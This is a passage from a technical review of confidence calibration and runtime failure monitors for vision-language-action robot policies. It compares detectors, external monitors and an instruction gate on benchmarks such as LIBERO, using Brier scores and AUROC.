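The lists are random, so the best prediction for a pattern that occurs n times is the average of its n lists. Positive and negative values increasingly cancel out, and the expected size of the prediction falls:

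expected squared length / number of entries = 1 / n

A pattern seen once scores 1, and one seen 100 times scores about 0.01, so a high score marks an unfamiliar state. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but not after it. Platt scaling then converts the scores into success probabilities using outcomes from completed rollouts.

On familiar LIBERO tasks, the score predicted π0.5's failures with an AUROC of 0.88. Always predicting the average success rate gave a lower calibration error (0.017 against 0.062) but an AUROC of only 0.5, no better than chance. Huang and colleagues describe the same problem with averaging over reworded instructions. On a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs tokens, this averaging had the lowest calibration error during execution, but after rescaling, most of its forecasts were close to the policy's average success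 rate.

The AUROC of 0.88 probably overstates how much warning a robot would get. The researchers scored each rollout at its halfway point, treating success as the end of a rollout. If failures run to the time limit, their halfway point comes later. For example, if a success takes 100 steps and a failure runs for 300, the success is scored at step 50 and the failure at step 150. A score that includes the step number could then separate them by elapsed time alone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results are retrospective.

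Brier scores support this concern. They measure the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. On π0.5, the constant forecast scored 0.094 and the full method 0.068, but a version without the step number scored 0.088, so most of the advantage depended on the step number. The step number could help the method judge each phase of the task better, as Huang and colleagues believe, or it could let the method use elapsed time as a clue to the outcome.

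Across 151 trials on a Franka arm, the Brier scores were 0.053 for putting a cup on a table, 0.155 for putting a toy duck in a cooker and 0.271 for folding a towel. Always forecasting each task's observed success rate would have scored better, at 0.038, 0.153 and 0.250. That comparison uses hindsight, but it suggests that the confidence score added little information about individual trials on the physical arm.

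### What failure detectors look for

A failure detector is a separate monitor that predicts during a rollout whether the policy will fail. *SAFE* (2025) trains one on internal activations from successful and failed rollouts, then tests it on tasks it was not trained on. *SAFECAST* (2026) builds on the same design and aims to keep the detector reliable when conditions change. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* also trains a detector using the outcomes of rollouts.

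Many detectors set their alarm threshold by conformal prediction. To allow false alarms in about 10% of successful rollouts, an engineer can record the highest risk score from each of many successful rollouts and choose a threshold that is above about 90% of those scores. SAFE and SAFECAST use a threshold that varies over time. The false-alarm rate is guaranteed only if new rollouts resemble those used to set the threshold, and they may not if the scene or request changes.

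VLA-FAIL needs no failed rollouts and combines two signals. One measures how far the activations f are from their average μ in the training data, allowing for their usual variation Σ:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

For a single number, this is the squared distance from the average in standard deviations, so a value three standard deviations away scores 9. The other signal compares successive action chunks. If a policy predicts ten steps and executes five before predicting again, the last five steps of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first five of the new one. Large, persistent differences between these overlapping steps suggest that the predicted motion keeps changing.

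Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL on six physical tasks and LIBERO-Plus. It was competitive with much slower methods and added only about 1% to π0.5's computing time. The chunk comparison worked well when the arm moved jerkily, and the distance measure tended to do better when the arm kept retrying or fell back on default actions that didn't suit the scene. But the researchers warn that VLA-FAIL can miss a policy that confidently ignores its instruction, because both the activations and the actions may look normal.

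*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) proposes separate familiarity scores for the camera images and the instruction, to show which input is unusual. These scores could help detect an unfamiliar object or sentence. But in many counterfactual tests, the scene and the instruction are each familiar and only their combination is new, so both scores could look normal.

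In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an alarm comes early enough to prevent the failure. They used a language model to label the failure time and type in 3,180 rollouts, mainly of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They trained their detector on the part of each failed rollout before the mistake, because later activations reflect a failure that has already happened.

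They scored detectors by the share of failures caught in time, averaged over false-alarm rates up to 40%. Raising alarms at random from the start would score 20%. For π0.5 on LIBERO's Long suite, their detector scored 75% on familiar tasks and 48% on unfamiliar ones, while a version of SAFE scored 76% and 35%. On unfamiliar physical tasks, their detector scored 26% and the SAFE version 25%, both only slightly above random alarms.

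The failures in such tests could include wrong choices, but an overall score doesn't separate them from slips and missed grasps. Podolinsky and colleagues show one case in which a robot told to put a bowl in the left-hand compartment of a drainer was about to put it in the right-hand one, and the detector raised an alarm beforehand. Because this is a single selected example, it doesn't show how often a detector would catch such mistakes.

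The definition of when a failure begins also matters. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) dates a failure from the last time the hand loses the required object or from when progress on the task falls behind nearly all successful attempts, whichever comes first. An arm that carries the wrong object and never touches the right one can meet only the second condition, so its failure counts as starting only when progress on the correct task falls behind, even if the arm reached for the wrong object much earlier.

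### Comparing the action with the request

Some monitors use a separate vision-language model to check whether the robot's actions match the request. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which combines such a model with a check on the consistency of action chunks. The model checks for a policy that moves consistently but makes no progress on its task. Together, the two checks detected more than 97% of failures in tests of diffusion policies.

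*I-FailSense* (2025) trains its monitor on almost exactly this error. Each negative example pairs a successful demonstration with the instruction for a similar task, such as lifting a different block. Because the movement itself is competent, the monitor has to compare it with the instruction to detect the error.

The external monitor in *Guardian* (2025) correctly identified 91% of successful executions. It caught 85% of executions in which the robot handled the wrong object, but only 61% of those in which the robot acted on the right object and left it in the wrong position or state. An external monitor can therefore detect many wrong choices, though it also makes mistakes about the scene.

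*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a check made before the robot moves. A vision-language model compares the predicted outcomes of several candidate actions with the request and can output "none of the above". This is the correct output if a shortcut sends every candidate to the wrong object, even when the candidates closely agree.

### When objects move or the task changes

Few studies measure confidence under the changes that expose shortcuts. Huang and colleagues tested VLAConf on LIBERO-PRO, including its position and task changes, but refitted the Platt scaling on outcomes from each changed suite. As in the invented example, refitting can remove an average error without revealing which rollouts will fail. It also prevents the test from showing whether a robot calibrated on familiar tasks would be overconfident after a change.

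The table compares VLAConf's Brier scores for π0.5 with those of a constant forecast at the observed success rate.

| Change | Success rate | Constant forecast | VLAConf before movement | VLAConf halfway through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 82.5% | 0.145 | 0.145 | 0.024 |
| Task | 3.5% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.004 |

Before the arm moved, VLAConf did no better than the constant forecast. It did far better halfway through, but the same question about elapsed time applies. The calibration error for changed tasks was below 0.01 at both points, but π0.5 almost never succeeded at these tasks, so a forecast of near-certain failure was nearly always right.

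These tests may also differ from the ones that exposed the shortcuts. Chen, Hou and colleagues measured success rates of 9 to 47% for π0.5 after position swaps, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) lists earlier scores of 8 to 38%. The 82.5% rate here suggests that the changes of position were smaller or easier. The 3.5% rate on changed tasks is closer to the earlier scores of 1 to 2% than to the 11 to 53% that Chen, Hou and colleagues found after fixing the instruction fault. If Huang and colleagues used the faulty code, π0.5 may have been following the only instruction it received.

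A direct test would run the same policy before and after a swap, keep the original calibration, and compare confidence between rollouts that reach the right object and those that reach the wrong one. None of these studies includes such a test. It would be especially useful for π0.5, which goes to the right object often enough to allow the comparison.

### Monitoring OpenVLA on forbidden and redirected tasks

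The most direct evidence comes from Srivastava and Aqlan, who compared several monitors on their forbidden tasks and on instructions that changed partway through. The monitors included action entropy, a probe that predicted success from the activations in OpenVLA's last layer, and a goal readout that estimated which of the ten Goal tasks the robot would complete.

They trained the monitors on ordinary rollouts and set each threshold to allow false alarms in about 10% of rollouts that followed the instruction. They then checked for alarms within 60 steps of the start or of the new instruction.

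OpenVLA did the forbidden task in 95 rollouts. In another 25, the robot stalled and so didn't violate the command. Entropy flagged 21% of the violations and 19% of the stalled rollouts, so it barely distinguished disobedience from compliance. The success probe, which here raised an alarm if it predicted success at the forbidden task, flagged only 7% of the violations.

The goal readout flagged all 95 violations, but also all 25 stalled rollouts. It reflected the task named in the prohibition, so a rule that flagged any instruction containing "not" would have done equally well.

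Changed instructions were a better test because the robot sometimes followed them. After excluding six rollouts that ended almost immediately, the researchers were left with 99 in which OpenVLA followed the new instruction and 180 in which it didn't. Most of the 180 were stalls, but in 17 the robot completed the wrong task.

For this test, the goal readout compared the tasks that the current instruction allowed with those it didn't:

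risk = log(highest probability of a task not allowed) − log(highest probability of an allowed task)

For instance, if a user changes the request from the stove to the plate and the readout still gives the stove a probability of 0.8 and the plate 0.1, the risk is log 8, or about 2.1. To avoid brief false alarms, the monitor responds only if the risk stays high for ten steps.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC for all the changed instructions, for comparisons within the same pair of tasks, and for the 17 wrong-task rollouts. The last column gives the share of the 180 unfollowed changes that each monitor flagged. The external probe uses the words of the instruction and image features from a separate vision network. The last monitor uses object and hand positions from the simulator.

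| Monitor | All changes | Within the same task pair | Wrong task completed | Unfollowed changes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 39% |
| Success probe | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 46% |
| Goal readout | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 88% |
| External probe | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 85% |
| True positions | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 81% |

The comparison within pairs matters because OpenVLA nearly always followed some instruction changes and never followed others. Over all changes, a predictor given only the pair of tasks and the time of the change reached an AUROC of 0.96, higher than any monitor. Within a pair, it reached 0.76 and the goal readout reached 0.88, though this difference could be due to chance. The readout's advantage over entropy and the success probe was clearer.

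Entropy ranked a wrong-task rollout above a compliant one about two times in three (AUROC 0.67 on the 17 wrong-task rollouts). It carried some information about the error, but was much less informative than a monitor that knew which task the user wanted. The external probe did about as well as the goal readout, so access to OpenVLA's activations brought no detectable benefit.

The experiment covers one model in one simulated scene, with a fixed list of ten tasks. A goal readout would also be less useful after a position swap. If π0.5 correctly selects the soup task but moves to the soup's old position, the readout could give "soup" and miss the error. Catching that error requires checking where the arm is heading.

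The direct evidence that a policy's confidence doesn't reveal when it is performing the wrong task well comes mainly from 95 forbidden tasks and 17 redirected ones, all performed by OpenVLA. Flow-matching policies may behave differently. The evidence for the failures themselves is broader, covering thousands of rollouts and more than a dozen policies, with supporting trials on physical arms.

### Checking whether the instruction changes the action

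Jang and colleagues tested a gate that checks whether the instruction has any effect. Before the arm moves, the gate computes one action chunk with the instruction and another with an empty one, using the same image and the same random noise. If the distance between the two chunks is too small, the arm stays still for the whole rollout.

The threshold depends on how much the policy's actions vary by chance. For each of 50 starting states, the researchers generated ten chunks from the same instruction with different noise and measured the distance between every pair, giving 2,250 distances. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile, so distances due to noise alone would rarely exceed it.

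For example, the threshold for their own GR00T checkpoint was 1.18. The typical distance was 2.67 for a normal Goal instruction, but 0.23 for "do something" and 0.18 for "xxx". The table shows how often the gate kept each checkpoint still when the instruction was empty, neutral or nonsense, and how the gate affected success on normal instructions.

| Checkpoint | Stayed still without a real task | Success without gate | Success with gate |
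|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, researchers' fine-tune | 98.5–100% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, official | 99–100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Fast-WAM | 96–100% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 100% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| π0.5 | 66–100% | 96.0% | 73.5% |

(An empty instruction always keeps the arm still, because the two chunks are then identical. The neutral and nonsense inputs are the real test.)

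On π0.5, the gate wrongly let through 34% of rollouts with "xxx" and 10.5% with "do something", and most of these ended with the robot completing a task. It also blocked 22% of normal instructions, mostly for three tasks, including π0.5's default task of putting the bowl on the plate. When the user asks for that task, the instruction hardly changes the action, so the gate blocks the request as if it were empty.

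The same problem could be worse on LIBERO's Object suite, where some policies hardly need the instruction to complete the task. A gate there might block many requests that the robot would have carried out correctly. Jang and colleagues tested the gate only on the Goal suite.

A large difference doesn't show that the robot will obey, either. When Jiang and colleagues changed the instruction, the predicted actions changed, but the policies usually still went for the original object. Random sentences generally changed the predictions more than naming another object in the scene did, so a gate based on the size of the change would tend to let random sentences through.

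The gate also checks only the first action chunk, so it can't detect a change of request later in the rollout. None of the methods that Jang and colleagues tried stopped the robot from starting when the instructed task was impossible in the scene. An instruction shortcut would be equally hard for the gate to detect, because after a swap the word "soup" can greatly change the action by sending the arm to the soup's old place.
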